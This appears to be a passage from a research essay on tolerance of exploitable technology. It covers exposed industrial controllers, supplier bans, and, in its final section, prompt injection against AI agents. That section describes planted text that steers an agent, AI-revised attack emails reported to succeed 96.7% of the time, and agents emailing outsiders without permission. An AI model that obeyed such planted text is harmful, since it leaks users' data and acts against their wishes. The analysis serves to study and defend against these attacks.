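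### Exposure from 2011 to 2026

*Better Safe Than Sorry*, a study of exposure over time by the security company Forescout, reports that a researcher named Leverett used Shodan to find more than 7,500 exposed industrial devices in 2011. By June 2017 Shodan listed 120,000. Search tools improved so much in between that nobody can say how much of the increase came from more devices being exposed. The later Bitsight figures below are easier to compare because they cover the same 13 protocols throughout. Hackread's *Global Exposure of 180,000 ICS/OT Devices Raises Safety Concerns* reports the figures for 2024.

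| Year | Shodan (devices) | Censys (hosts) | Bitsight (addresses per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 120,000 | No figure | No figure |
| 2021 | 80,800 | No figure | No figure |
| 2024 | 111,100 | 129,000 | Rose from about 160,000 to over 180,000 |
| 2025 | No figure | No figure | About 170,000 for most of the year |
| 2026 | No figure | 134,000 | No figure |

Shodan's count was only 7% lower in April 2024 than in 2017, despite a dip around 2021. Forescout suggests that some increases came from Shodan starting to detect more protocols, and others from remote working during the pandemic. Bitsight's *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* warned that the number of exposed devices might reach 200,000 within a year, but it levelled off. Rodda and Mavroudis found only 68,243 devices on Shodan in 2025, but they searched for 15 protocols one by one, so their figure doesn't show a fall.

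Nobody knows how many controllers exist, so the exposed share could have fallen even if the number exposed stayed flat. If the total number of controllers grew from 10 million to 12 million while 120,000 stayed exposed, the exposed share would fall from 1.2% to 1%.

The trend also differs widely between countries. Between June 2017 and January 2024, Shodan's count for the United States fell from nearly 56,000 to 30,000, while Spain's rose 82% and Italy's 58%. Some declines followed specific warnings. In December 2017, a researcher reported that thousands of Lantronix devices were leaking their passwords, and the number online began to fall early the next year. The number of Tridium building systems online also began to fall after an FBI alert in December 2019. Forescout treats these as correlations. Shadowserver's data show a much smaller American decline, from about 32,000 to 29,500 between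 2022 and 2024, so part of the drop in Shodan's count may come from how Shodan scans.

### Stuxnet, Basecamp and the Ukrainian grid

Stuxnet, the most famous attack on industrial controllers, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, even though the plant's control network was not connected to the internet. Researchers discovered the malware in 2010. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and later expanded enrichment. It wanted enriched uranium so badly that it was unlikely to give up automated centrifuges, and other plant owners could assume that no state would go to such lengths to attack them.

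In January 2012, Project Basecamp, a group of researchers organised by the security firm Digital Bond, published flaws in controllers from several leading manufacturers, hoping to shock the industry into fixing them. Scans from those years are too inconsistent to show whether operators responded immediately. But five years later Shodan still listed around 120,000 exposed devices, so the publicity had not driven such equipment off the internet.

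In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. A year later they blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Ukrainian crews restored power partly by operating equipment by hand, and the utilities kept their control systems. The malware in the 2016 attack used IEC 104, a common protocol for controlling power grids. Umbelino reports that most equipment using this protocol still can't check who sent a command, and that the number of exposed addresses using it in Lithuania roughly doubled during 2025. Decoys or changes in scanning could explain some of that increase, and Umbelino calls for an investigation.

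### Unitronics before and after the attacks

Unitronics is an Israeli company whose controllers have built-in screens. In November 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, a group calling itself Cyber Av3ngers put an anti-Israel message on the screens of Unitronics controllers in several countries. The United States links the group to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The victims included the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and a brewery in Pittsburgh. Most suffered little beyond the defaced screens, but the attack disrupted a community's water service in Ireland for two days.

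Forescout found more than 1,800 exposed Unitronics controllers at the time of the attacks and 937 in early February 2024, a fall of almost half. The difference in timing between countries makes this close to a natural experiment. Attackers hit Unitronics controllers in Israel in February 2022, and exposure there began to fall early that year. In the United States, it began to fall only at the end of 2023. American owners had the same equipment and could have read about the Israeli attacks, but they mostly waited until attackers reached their own country. A change in Shodan's methods is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably have affected both countries at once.

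Private warnings had a weaker effect. Forescout had identified dozens of owners of exposed controllers from two other manufacturers, Schneider Electric and Wago, and reported them to CISA. A year later, about 30% of the controllers were no longer reachable and another 20% had closed the industrial connection, but half were unchanged. These owners may have differed from Unitronics users in other ways. Forescout also saw exposure fall for devices with two flawed pieces of network software that nobody was known to have attacked, so exposure can fall without attacks. For one of the two, it had first risen by almost 50%.

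A utility can restrict access to an exposed controller by putting it behind a secure gateway, and still use it to run the same pump. Unitronics made a small redesign in late 2023, when it got rid of its default password.

The decline had stopped by 2025. Censys' *ICS and Iran* (2025) counted 1,622 exposed Unitronics systems in January 2025 and 1,697 in June, and Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) counted 1,649 in March 2026. Owners were no longer disconnecting controllers faster than others connected them. The higher counts don't show a rebound from Forescout's 937, because that figure came from Shodan rather than Censys. In Israel, exposure fell from May 2025, around the time of a war with Iran, then rose steadily from late September. Some owners may have disconnected their controllers while the danger seemed high and reconnected them afterwards. Australia had the most exposed units in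 both Censys studies, even though the Australian Cyber Security Centre had warned about the 2023 attacks.

### American water systems in 2026

Rockwell Automation told customers in 2018, 2024 and March 2026 not to connect its controllers directly to the internet. Forescout (2026) found that the number of exposed controllers peaked at 7,814 in March 2020, eighteen months after the first warning, and fell to 4,169 by June 2026.

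In April 2026, US agencies warned that attackers linked to Iran were disrupting exposed controllers, including Rockwell's, according to EPA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). On 22 July the agencies added Siemens and Schneider Electric equipment to the warning. Five days later, water utilities began reporting a wave of attacks.

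The attackers locked staff out of Rockwell controllers and cut off their view of the equipment. Rockwell Automation (2026) acknowledged that some of the controllers had no password until the attackers set one. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states, with effects including flooding and loss of water pressure. The count later reached at least 12 states, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026). CISA said attackers targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* (2026).

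Nobody had publicly confirmed a link to Iran when Forescout wrote in August. Cyber Av3ngers is a plausible suspect, because Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in November that the group had spent 18 months building ways to tamper with controllers, with American water utilities among the targets (ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026)).

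Forescout counted 4,407 Rockwell controllers exposed to the internet on 3 August, 6% more than in June. The count came only a week after the attacks began, whereas the Unitronics figures cover more than two months, so it is too early to show that owners ignored the attacks. It does show that thousands of controllers were still online after the warnings in March, April and July.

### The train-brake radio link

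Freight trains in North America carry a small device on the last car that reports to the locomotive by radio. It replaced the caboose, the crew car at the back of the train. The device can also receive commands to apply the rear brakes, according to SecurityWeek, but the radio link can't verify who sent them.

Neil Smith, an independent researcher, reported the weakness to the US government in 2012 and again in 2024, according to Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*. The government did not publish its advisory until July 2025. The advisory, CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), warns that an attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail.

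Particle.news reports that the Association of American Railroads declined to repair the old system and plans to introduce a replacement by 2027. The advisory text in GCVE's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025) confirms that the association is pursuing new equipment and protocols but gives no date for them. Siemens, one of the affected manufacturers, says no software fix is planned. If the replacement arrives on time, railways will have used the vulnerable link for 15 years after Smith's first report.

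Railways had some reason to wait. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025) shows that the official record listed no known exploitation when the advisory came out. Railways also exchange cars and locomotives, so a new radio link has to work with many organisations' equipment, as ADS-B does. But these reasons explain a slow replacement better than 13 years without a public federal advisory. Trains kept running throughout, which makes this one of the longest documented cases of tolerating a known vulnerability.

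### The operators' defence

Operators can fairly say that most attacks on industrial controllers have caused little physical harm. The Unitronics attackers mostly changed what the screens displayed. Attackers hit more than 30 Minnesota water systems in July 2026, and state officials reported no effect on drinking water quality. Criminals who want money also have little to gain from controlling someone else's pump, which fits Florêncio and Herley's explanation of why so many weak targets go unharmed.

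But political attackers don't need to make a profit, and the harm in 2026 went beyond defaced screens to include boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation in the wider campaign (CISA, 2026). The attack record is also incomplete. Umbelino cites an estimate by Dragos, an industrial security company, that fewer than 10% of industrial networks have monitoring, so some operators may never learn that a pump stopped because of an attack.

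Manual operation limited the damage. The FBI and EPA found that the effects on a utility depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual control. Manual control gets harder as the number of sites grows. The city of Plymouth, Minnesota, had two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations among its affected equipment. If staff had to visit each pumping station for half an hour every four hours, the visits alone would take 42 hours of work a day. A city that automated its stations to employ fewer people may not have enough workers for this.

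Cost gives some utilities a stronger reason than others not to isolate their systems. Suppose a utility would pay $15,000 a year to put its remote sites behind a secure gateway, and an attack would cost it $300,000 in overtime and repairs. If the gateway stopped every attack, it would be worth buying if the yearly chance of an attack was above 5%.

Events in July 2026 give a rough idea of that chance. Shodan listed 2,844 exposed Rockwell controllers in the United States, and attackers targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in one month. If each system had one controller and all of them were on Shodan's list, attackers targeted about 3.5% of the listed controllers. Many of the listed controllers probably weren't in water systems, though. If only a third were, attackers targeted more than 10% of those, and the gateway would be worth its price. In a quiet year, the same utility could have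 saved money by doing nothing, especially since its customers bear the cost of boiling their water.

All of this assumes that someone at the utility knew about the exposure and considered the risk. Forescout found many exposed controllers inside ready-made units, such as boilers and pump systems, that contractors had installed, and thinks most owners didn't know about them. In France, exposed controllers at five small hydroelectric stations with at least three different owners traced back to the same contractor. CISA likewise warned that contractors' mobile modems may not appear in a utility's records. Much of the apparent tolerance of exposure in the scan data may therefore be ignorance, and better records might reduce exposure more than stronger warnings would.

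### Disconnected equipment and cancelled automation

*Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities took systems offline and switched to manual operation during the July attacks. This halted automated control, but as an emergency measure. The fall in exposed Unitronics controllers is better evidence of a deliberate, longer-lasting change, though that change was mostly in how staff reached the controllers.

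Public examples of plants cancelling planned automation for fear of hacking are hard to find. The closest thing to an official retreat from automation is a pilot programme that Congress approved in 2019 to study defences for the American energy system, including analogue and manual controls. It did not require utilities to remove anything. Umbelino reports that newer controllers have more connections, including built-in web servers and links to cloud services.

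Governments have gone further when they distrusted a manufacturer. Lithuania, for example, restricts Chinese remote access to solar installations because of who might use that access, whether or not anyone has attacked the equipment.

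## Government bans on equipment from distrusted suppliers

Lithuania restricts solar installations according to who could access them remotely, and other governments have judged drones and cars similarly. Officials usually cite security as the reason for such bans. The bans are clearly documented cases of stopped deployment, but it is hard to tell how much exploitability contributed to them, because these governments also compete with China for trade and military power.

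### The Army's order against DJI

On 2 August 2017, the US Army, citing "cyber vulnerabilities", ordered its members to stop using all drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian drone market. The order also covered any system with DJI components or software, and soldiers had to uninstall the company's apps and remove batteries and storage media, according to Fortune's *U.S. Army Stops Using Chinese-Made Drones Over Cyber Fears* (2017).

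According to the National Security Archive's *Military Concerns over Chinese DJI Drones* (2019), a Navy memo from that May drew on public research suggesting that the drone's data link was vulnerable and that the system could upload images, video or flight data without the operator knowing. But the Navy noted that nobody had completed a thorough study of the drones' cyber vulnerabilities.

DJI complained that the Army had not consulted it, as sUAS News' *US Army calls for units to discontinue use of DJI equipment* (2017) reports. The company later said it had "long since addressed" the concerns in the Navy memo, according to CyberScoop's *Navy letter shows military worried about unknown vulnerabilities in DJI drones*.

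The Pentagon had been more tolerant of flaws in its own equipment. It knew for over a decade that outsiders could watch the Predator's unencrypted video, but kept flying the aircraft while it slowly added encryption. Distrust of China may explain the difference, but another possible reason is that commanders had no replacement for the Predator, while the Army could manage without hobbyist quadcopters.

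### The Interior Department's grounded fleet

The US Department of the Interior uses drones to map habitats, count animals and fight wildfires. In October 2019 it stopped all non-emergency drone flights. An order in January 2020 continued the grounding for drones made by certain foreign-owned companies or containing certain of their components. In practice, the order covered the department's entire fleet of more than 800 drones.

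GAO's *Federal Lands* (2024) gives figures for the four bureaus that flew the most. In the table below, flights and purchases are totals for those four, while the average price is for the whole department, in 2023 dollars.

| Fiscal year | Flights | Drones bought | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 4,165 | 192 | $1,208 |
| 2018 | 7,882 | 236 | $3,678 |
| 2019 | 8,741 | 264 | $2,768 |
| 2020 | 2,392 | 5 | $2,037 |
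| 2021 | 2,760 | 0 | No figure |
| 2022 | 3,530 | 2 | $14,201 |
| 2023 | 3,655 | 21 | $15,113 |

Flights fell 73% in a year. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Program 2020 Use Report* also provides an estimate of D₀, the deployment that would have happened otherwise. Across all its bureaus, the department had expected more than 13,000 flights in fiscal 2020 but made 3,621, at least 9,400 fewer. The pandemic, which disrupted fieldwork from March 2020, probably accounts for some of the shortfall, but the grounding had begun more than four months earlier.

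Some of the lost work had no good substitute. The Fish and Wildlife Service had used drones to monitor the habitat of an endangered butterfly in Wisconsin. During the grounding, two employees did the work on foot for three months, and an official told GAO that drones would have covered nine times the area. The National Park Service could not survey sea turtles, and the Geological Survey cancelled a study of a cliff at Harpers Ferry because only drones could photograph all of it.

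The grounding also exposed people to other dangers. Fire crews use drones to start controlled burns, which clear dead brush before it can feed a wildfire. Without drones, crews often use a helicopter, which carries three people at low altitude and sometimes through smoke. Futurism reported that a leaked department memo warned that refusing to buy more of these drones "directly transfers risk to firefighters" and that the department would complete only 28% of its planned burns in 2020.

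Security was only one of the Interior Department's reasons for grounding its drones. The department said it acted on "cybersecurity, technology and domestic production concerns" (quoted in Doyle, 2020, *Interior grounds drones indefinitely over security fears*). The order stated that it was meant to help build up American drone manufacturing.

The department also had evidence that it could manage the risk. *DOI makes it official* reports that it had spent 15 months testing high-security DJI models and recommended them in July 2019, a few months before the grounding. DJI argued that the decision therefore had "nothing to do with security". In May 2021, a departmental review concluded that existing precautions were sufficient, partly because most of the land was open to the public and far from anything secret. The department let its old drones resume ordinary flights 17 months later, but still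 refused to buy more of them.

The department estimated that drones saved it $15.7 million in 2019 compared with older methods. If two-thirds of that came from work that the order stopped, the grounding cost about $10 million a year. Under the decision rule from the theory section, the grounding made sense on security grounds alone only if the expected annual loss from spying or sabotage was higher than that. The department's own reviewers thought the risk was low.

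Flights in 2023 were still 58% below the 2019 level, even though the drones were legal to fly again. Many of the drones were wearing out, and the permitted replacements were too expensive and unreliable to take over most of the work. Replacements cost more than five times as much, so the money that bought 264 drones in 2019 would have bought about 48 in 2023. Early tests of permitted models also found propeller problems that made some of them crash.

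### The FCC's list

The next major restriction also affected private buyers. On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of security risks. The FCC will not approve new models of listed equipment. According to a 2025 alert from the law firm Wiley, *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action*, the decision followed a determination by an unnamed group of government agencies.

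According to the law firm Pillsbury, the listing applies to drones made in any foreign country, not just China, even if the manufacturer is American-owned. The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can clear a product. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Covered List Updated to Include Certain Drones and Related Components* (2026) reports an exemption until 1 January 2027 for drones on the Blue UAS list, the Pentagon's list of models it has vetted.

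At first, the listing blocked only new models. Owners could keep flying their existing drones, and shops could keep importing and selling models that the FCC had already approved, as Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC's Covered List* (2026) explains. If a typical drone lasts three to five years, as the Interior Department's do, the listing could take years to change what Americans fly.

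In July 2026 the FCC proposed to go further and ban the import and marketing of previously approved equipment from nine companies, though owners could keep flying the drones they had (sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026)). *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved* (Popa, 2026) reports that the proposal would cover DJI models with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying equipment. None of these features makes a drone easier to hijack, although a better camera does collect more information that a spy could steal. Nearly all of those who commented on the plan opposed it, and even DJI's American rival Skydio did not fully endorse it, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. People who own such drones had the most reason to comment, so the figure is weak evidence of wider public opinion.

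Earlier federal bans had done little to weaken DJI's market position. Industry estimates, which use different methods, have mostly put its share of the American civilian market at 70% or more since 2017. This is unsurprising, because federal agencies buy few drones. The Interior Department bought 850 in seven years, while American businesses registered hundreds of thousands. Police forces and farmers who read about the Army's order could have switched brands, but DJI's drones were usually cheaper and better, and most buyers evidently stayed with the company.

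### Chinese and Russian technology in cars

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, restricts cars according to who supplied their technology. It covers the equipment that lets a car communicate with the outside world, such as its mobile modem, and the software that drives an automated car (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain*, 2025).

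| What the rule bars | From |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars with Chinese or Russian communication or self-driving software | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of new connected cars by manufacturers with close enough ties to China or Russia, even if they build the cars in America | Model year 2027 |
| Importing Chinese or Russian communication hardware | Model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year |

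The rule allows the department to authorise exceptions. In May 2026, Volvo Cars, which the Chinese company Geely controls, announced that it had received one. In June the department refused one to Polestar, another Geely company, which must stop selling new cars in the United States from model year 2027 (Mannes and Shepardson, *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban*). A Volvo plant in South Carolina builds one of the barred models (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). The department doesn't publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether Volvo had better security than Polestar or only better connections.

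American companies have also had to adapt. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford applied for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus because a factory in China installs the car's software, which was written in the US. General Motors told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027. Yu's *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (July 2026) describes a bill that would add ownership thresholds and could apply to more carmakers based outside China.

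Carmakers have mostly responded with redesign, by changing suppliers and factories, and there is no sign that Americans will have fewer connected cars. The rule may have kept Chinese brands out, but a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars was already doing that.

### Limits on access to buses and solar plants

European authorities have more often kept the equipment and restricted the supplier's access to it. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, which blocked outside signals. It found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access included the battery and power controls. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates remotely.

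Ruter found a capability but reported no misuse of it. The comparison also doesn't show that Chinese buses are less secure than European ones of the same age, since newer vehicles of every make tend to have more connections. Ruter kept its Chinese buses running and announced stricter security requirements for future purchases, but no general ban on Chinese manufacturers. It is not clear from the announcement whether the bus companies that work for Ruter then ordered fewer Chinese vehicles.

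Solar inverters raise the same problem on a larger scale. An inverter turns the current from solar panels into the kind the grid uses, and manufacturers often connect to it remotely for maintenance. Chinese companies supply most of the inverters in Europe. Switching off 100,000 home systems of 10 kilowatts each on a sunny day would remove a gigawatt from the grid, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

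Lithuania's law, passed in November 2024, stops Chinese suppliers from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners can keep their Chinese inverters if they cut or secure the remote connection. The law therefore directly addresses the weakness, remote access, with little loss of generating capacity, but the size limit excludes most homes.

### Unitree: proven flaws without a ban

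Unitree, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and humanoid robots, is a useful comparison because researchers have demonstrated specific flaws in its products. In March 2025, researchers disclosed that outsiders could take over one of its robot dogs through a preinstalled remote-access service. In September, others showed that a nearby attacker could gain full control of several newer models, including humanoids, and that one compromised robot could infect another. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

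The company says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025. Most of the year had passed before the second disclosure, and interest in humanoids was growing so quickly that even a large loss of customers would be hard to see. Many buyers were also laboratories and universities, where a hijacked robot can do limited harm. Still, sales did not collapse, even though buyers had better evidence of exploitability than the Army had about DJI in 2017.

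### Security or rivalry

Critics say that measures like these are motivated by competition between states, and that security is a pretext. If exploitability were the real reason, officials should be able to name a weakness, should apply the same standard to domestic products, and should lift the restriction once the weakness is fixed.

| Measure | Weakness named | Similar domestic products | Effect of a repair |
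|---|---|---|---|
| Army order, 2017 | Possible data leaks and a weak data link, not fully studied | Not covered | No published condition for lifting the order |
| Interior grounding, 2020 | General concern about data | Covered only if they had barred foreign components | Flights resumed after a review; purchases did not |
| FCC listing, 2025 | General national security risk | Not covered | The Pentagon or Homeland Security may clear a product |
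| Connected-vehicle rule, 2025 | Supplier's access to a car's data and controls | Covered if they use Chinese or Russian technology | The Commerce Department may authorise exceptions |
| Lithuanian law, 2024 | Remote control of power plants | Not covered unless a distrusted country has access | Owners may keep the equipment once they secure the connection |

None of the American measures does well on this test. To support the connected-vehicle rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security even cites an attack in which researchers took over functions of a car and extracted private data. The Bureau does not name the carmaker, but the details match a 2023 demonstration on a Tesla. American cars with such flaws remain on sale under the rule.

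Officials reply to the critics that the weakness that matters is the supplier itself, because it must obey a rival government. The bureau argues that Chinese law can compel companies to help the security services and sometimes forbids them to reveal the request. It also says that companies must report newly discovered flaws to the Chinese authorities before repairing them, which gives the state a store of flaws to exploit.

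If this is right, no repair by the supplier can resolve the concern. Even if testers proved that a car's software was flawless today, the manufacturer could send it different software tomorrow. Such a car is exploitable in the sense used here because an adversary could take it over, even though the engineers made no mistake. In 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye were shut down remotely in the United States during a commercial dispute between Deye and its American distributor, which showed that suppliers can have this kind of power.

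The argument includes no estimate of how likely such an order is. One critic told the bureau that the threat was hypothetical, since Chinese companies have good reason to avoid provoking a conflict. The bureau accepted that many of the risks were "forward-looking" but answered that the strategic benefit of an attack might outweigh the harm to China. That is plausible in a war over Taiwan but much less so in peacetime. China has applied similar reasoning to American products, barring Teslas from some military sites in 2021 because of their cameras.

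The officials' argument fits the connected-vehicle rule fairly well. The rule names two countries, and the bureau cut the rule's scope from six vehicle systems to two after public comments. The rule also inconveniences Ford and shuts out a car built by American workers, which a purely protectionist rule probably would not do.

Concern about Chinese control of suppliers doesn't explain the FCC's listing well. The listing covers new models from drone makers in countries such as France and Japan, which Beijing doesn't control, unless the U.S. government clears them. The FCC (2025) announced the decision as a way to "Unleash American Drone Dominance", and warned that criminals and terrorists could use drones to threaten the public. But a terrorist could use an American drone too. Protecting domestic manufacturers explains the breadth of the listing better than any weakness in the drones does.

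Bans can also discourage people from using equipment that remains legal. Congress exempted drones for fighting wildfires from its restrictions on federal agencies, but an Interior official told GAO that the department was reluctant to buy the cheaper foreign models in case a later law banned them. A Geological Survey official said the agency's science centres had become less interested in investing in expensive drones and the staff to fly them because the government might shut the programme down again.

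## AI agents: release decisions, practitioner surveys and adoption

Companies that sell AI agents often warn customers that strangers can mislead the product, whereas news of flaws in cars and drones has mostly come from outside researchers. Buyers of agents therefore have less excuse for not knowing about the weakness.

### How planted text misleads an agent

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a person who asks an AI to find apartments that meet certain criteria. Somebody has planted text in one listing to make the AI recommend it regardless of what the person wants. If the attack works, the person gets a worse recommendation.

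The possible harm grows with the agent's powers. An agent that only makes recommendations might waste its user's time, but one that can read and send email might leak bank statements.

Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security, attributes the weakness to how language models process input. A model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the contents of a web page as a single sequence of text. According to Fogel, no reliable mechanism gives some parts of that sequence more authority than others (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A word processor doesn't have this problem because it can display the instructions in a letter without following them.

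The software developer Simon Willison calls one combination of features the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Meta has proposed that an agent should have at most two of the three unless a person approves its actions. This would rule out an unsupervised email assistant, which has to read private mail, accept messages from strangers and send replies. These abilities make the assistant both useful and exploitable, much like the networked radar in Schneider's paradox. Fogel considers Meta's rule helpful but incomplete, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the features.

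### Whether anyone can solve it

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type for its user. The statement is more believable because it counted against a product OpenAI was selling.

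In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) explain why it may be impossible to solve prompt injection completely. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if this is true and refuse otherwise. A filter for suspicious commands won't help, because the true and false emails can be identical.

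Their proof concerns an appropriate request and an attack that give the agent the same information. The agent must therefore act on each with the same probability, q. It wrongly refuses the appropriate request with probability 1 − q and wrongly acts on the attack with probability q. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other.

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 emails claiming approvals it can't check, and ten of the claims are false. If it accepts them all, it falls for ten attacks; if it rejects them all, it avoids these attacks but blocks 990 legitimate requests, and its owner will probably stop using it. If the agent could look up 900 of the approvals in company records, it would have to guess about only 100, though attackers would concentrate on the kinds of claim it can't look up.

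The title therefore claims more than the proof shows. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that such indistinguishable pairs will always exist, because their existence depends on what the agent can verify. An agent that asks its user before every payment can avoid the problem for payments, but is less autonomous. The argument implies limits on what an agent can safely do alone, but doesn't rule out useful agents under supervision.

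### Defences in late 2026

Tests against a fixed set of attacks show large improvements. When Anthropic began a pilot of a Claude agent for the Chrome browser in August 2025, safeguards cut the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Willison called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) reports that no attack in the evaluation developed for the pilot succeeded against three newer models, even without some of the additional safeguards.

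A perfect score on an old test is weaker evidence of security than it sounds. The pilot's test had 123 cases. If the later test used the same number, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.4% for similar attacks. Developers can also train models against known kinds of attack, whereas a real attacker can keep changing the message until it works.

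Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model than those in Anthropic's later test. Attack emails that were not revised made it send an unauthorised message in 0.67% of cases. When another AI could revise the emails after each failure, the success rate rose to 96.7%. The attacking AI had advantages that an outsider might lack, including a copy of the assistant's instructions and many attempts. But the best emails also worked unchanged on other companies' models, in 63.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

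Some defences made matters worse. In one test, the user had asked for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent any email. When the sender of an incoming message claimed authority to request an email, a model trained by its developers to resist prompt injection sent one in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the model it was based on. Clear instructions helped more. In a separate test without an attacker, GPT-5.4 contacted outsiders without permission in 34% of scenarios, and in none after the user said that outside messages needed approval. The same instruction reduced the rate for an older model, GPT-5.2, from 65% to 12%.

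OpenAI now puts more emphasis on limiting the damage from an attack. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps the refunds. ChatGPT similarly checks whether an agent is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party. If so, it either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

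This approach treats the weakness as permanent and limits what an attacker can gain from it. If a cap reduces the worst loss from $10,000 to $100, an agent can fall for attacks 20 times as often and lose a fifth as much on average. The cap also makes the agent less useful, because it can't handle honest requests above $100.

### When developers held agents back

On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released its first agent for operating a computer, as Engadget's *Anthropic is letting Claude AI control your PC* (2024) reports. OpenAI released a comparable agent, Operator, 93 days later. The technology publication The Information reported that concern about prompt injection had delayed Operator, according to an early January 2025 update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024).

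The 93 days measure how far OpenAI was behind a rival, but its own delay could have been shorter or longer. OpenAI hadn't missed an announced launch date. Bloomberg had reported in November 2024 that the company planned a January launch, and Operator appeared on 23 January. Any delay must therefore have come before that plan or fallen within January. Operator also had other shortcomings that could have delayed its release. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) acknowledges that the agent struggled with slideshows and calendars.

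Operator came with more safeguards than Anthropic's agent had at launch. It asked for approval before placing an order or sending an email, handed control to the user for passwords and payment details, and declined bank transactions. The user had to supervise it closely on sensitive sites. A separate AI model monitored it for suspicious behaviour and could pause the task. OpenAI hasn't said which of these safeguards it added during the reported delay, so it may have planned some from the start.

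Anthropic knew about the same weakness but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its computer-use agent scored 14.9% on a test of computer tasks on which people generally score 70–75%. *Developing a computer use model* warns users about prompt injection but argues that it was probably better to release the feature while models were still fairly limited, so that developers could deal with safety problems "before the stakes are too high". On this reasoning, a known weakness can be a reason to deploy early, because waiting would mean discovering the problems in a more capable agent.

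The argument works only if developers learn from the early release faster than agents gain powers and users. It also suits a company that wants to beat its rivals to market. Landymore's *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"* cites The Information's account that some OpenAI employees were surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" approach. Anthropic had advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said his company would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same.

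Zaremba's complaint suggests one reason Anthropic and OpenAI might have made different decisions. If a better-known company gets more blame for the same failure, it bears more of the loss and, under the decision rule, should be more cautious. Anthropic's release was also a beta for developers, whereas OpenAI was preparing a product for ordinary subscribers. But both statements come from people at OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, who had an interest in making their own later launch look responsible.

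Later releases expanded access in stages.

| Date | Product | Who could use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude computer use | Developers, in a public beta | Warnings and advice on precautions |
| January 2025 | Operator | Subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan in the US | Approval for significant actions; no bank transactions |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator | ChatGPT subscribers | Approval for significant actions; supervision on sensitive sites |
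| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Pilot users | Permission for each site; some high-risk sites blocked |
| November 2025 | Claude for Chrome | All subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan | Users could approve a whole plan at once |
| 2026 | Claude in Chrome | All paid plans | Automatic blocking of actions that don't match the request |

The Chrome agent spent about three months in its pilot before Anthropic opened it to all Max subscribers. Anthropic says improvements in resisting prompt injection informed that decision. This is fairly direct evidence that exploitability delayed wider deployment, although the company was also testing whether the product worked. Anthropic expanded access before it had fully solved the problem, and its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still warns of "inherent risks" in 2026.

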